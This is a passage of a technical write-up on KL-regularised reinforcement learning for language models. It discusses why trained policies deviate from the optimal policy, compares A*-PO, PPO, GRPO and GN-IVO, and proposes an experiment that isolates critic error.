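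- **Clipping:** Tang and colleagues point out that clipping the log-ratio in the KL penalty reduces noise but changes the objective, and more samples do not remove this difference. Beyond the clipping threshold, the penalty stops growing, so points there can leave the line even if every advantage is exact. PPO's own clipping can also slow or distort the approach.
- **Limited capacity:** The network may be unable to change one response's probability without changing others. When Zhao and colleagues trained only a linear output layer, the distances from π* were larger than with more flexible networks.
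- **Errors in the KL estimate:** GRPO's usual penalty has the wrong expected gradient and bends the line, even when the advantages are correct.
- **Too few steps:** At small β, the slope can remain well below 1 for a long time.

A control run with RLOO, which has no critic, can help separate these problems from critic error. It should use the same network, prompts and number of steps, and subtract the KL penalty from the reward. Any scatter in the control must then come from something other than a critic. Its updates have different noise, however, so the comparison is most reliable late in training and with small steps.

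### Fitting the optimum by regression

A*-PO uses essentially the same plot as a training objective. It samples one response per prompt from the current policy and minimises

(β·log(π/π_ref) − (r − V̂))²

where V̂ is the advance estimate of β·log Z. This is β² times the squared vertical distance from the line that describes π*. The loss is zero for every response when V̂ is exact and π equals π*.

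Errors in V̂ do not change the expected gradient of this loss on fresh responses. V̂ acts as a baseline, so the expected gradient is always −2β times the policy gradient of J. Minimising the loss therefore moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as an exact policy gradient step. Brantley and colleagues prove a version of this for policies whose logits are linear functions of fixed features. Their convergence bound for gradient descent on these policies has no term for the error in V̂, though their more general bound does.

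This also explains why A*-PO can use different values of β to estimate log Z and to train the policy. For a problem with a reference success rate of 1 per cent, V̂ is about 0.03 at β = 0.5, but β·log Z is 0.995 at the training value of 0.001. This large error only adds noise when the responses are fresh. In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of reference samples from 1 to 32 steadily raised the training reward, while the benchmark score levelled off at about eight samples. Less noise could explain the improvement, but the runs took two gradient steps per batch, so errors in V̂ may also have had a small effect because some responses were slightly outdated.

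A*-PO's clearest advantage is speed. In runs on long reasoning problems, it took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was almost the same, at 21.6 per cent for A*-PO, 21.5 for PPO and 21.0 for GRPO. Given 32 attempts at each problem, PPO solved 55.0 per cent of them at least once, compared with 50.8 for A*-PO and 49.2 for GRPO. Policies with nearly equal average accuracy can therefore differ considerably in the range of problems they solve.

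A better score also doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is closer to π*. At β = 0.001, raising the success rate by one percentage point reduces KL(π‖π*) by about 10, while losing nine-tenths of the correct solutions adds only 2.3. So a policy can move closer to π* by this measure while losing most of its variety, and KL(π*‖π) can increase at the same time. Benchmark scores are even less direct, because benchmarks use new problems and often grade only the model's most likely answer.

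*Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GN-IVO, a method that avoids estimating log Z. GN-IVO samples a group of responses and cuts them all off at a randomly chosen position. It then trains the policy so that the ratios of its new probabilities to its old ones, normalised to sum to 1 across the group, match the similarly normalised values of exp(r/β). Z cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt. Choi and colleagues prove that this objective recovers the correct value of each partial response, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the optimal policy.

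The practical version of the method normalises the rewards within each sampled group, unlike the version in the proof. In the earlier example, first token C always earns 0.5 and D earns 1 or 0 equally often under π_ref, and π* chooses D 98.7 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. In a group of two containing both tokens, the normalised target gives D a weight of 0.993 if it earns 1 and 0.007 if it earns 0. These weights average 0.5, so the part of the loss that compares first tokens favours choosing C and D equally often. This error shrinks with larger groups and does not occur in the loss on complete responses.

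GN-IVO also replaces its reference policy with the current policy after every iteration, which can lower the effective β, as with the reference resets described earlier. Choi and colleagues report higher rewards than standard reinforcement learning methods on several text-generation and reasoning tasks. But with a moving reference policy, a higher reward can mean the policy has moved past the original π* rather than closer to it.

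### Testing critic error on its own

None of these experiments measures the distance from π* while varying only critic error. Zhao and colleagues measure the distance but compare complete algorithms, while Brantley and colleagues remove the critic but also change several other settings. The calibration experiment by Bereket and Leskovec uses a task with a known ideal policy, but it isolates the division by the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage estimator rather than critic error.

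A direct test seems feasible on short problems that the reference policy solves at least occasionally, because rejection sampling can supply exact samples from π*. The experiment would start with an accurate critic, add a known error that differs between possible next tokens, and keep the network, prompts and number of steps the same. It would measure both KL distances at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 over a long run. With λ = 1, the added error should increase only the noise, and its effect should shrink with the step size. With λ = 0.95, part of the distance should remain, and for small errors it should grow roughly with the square of the error divided by β.
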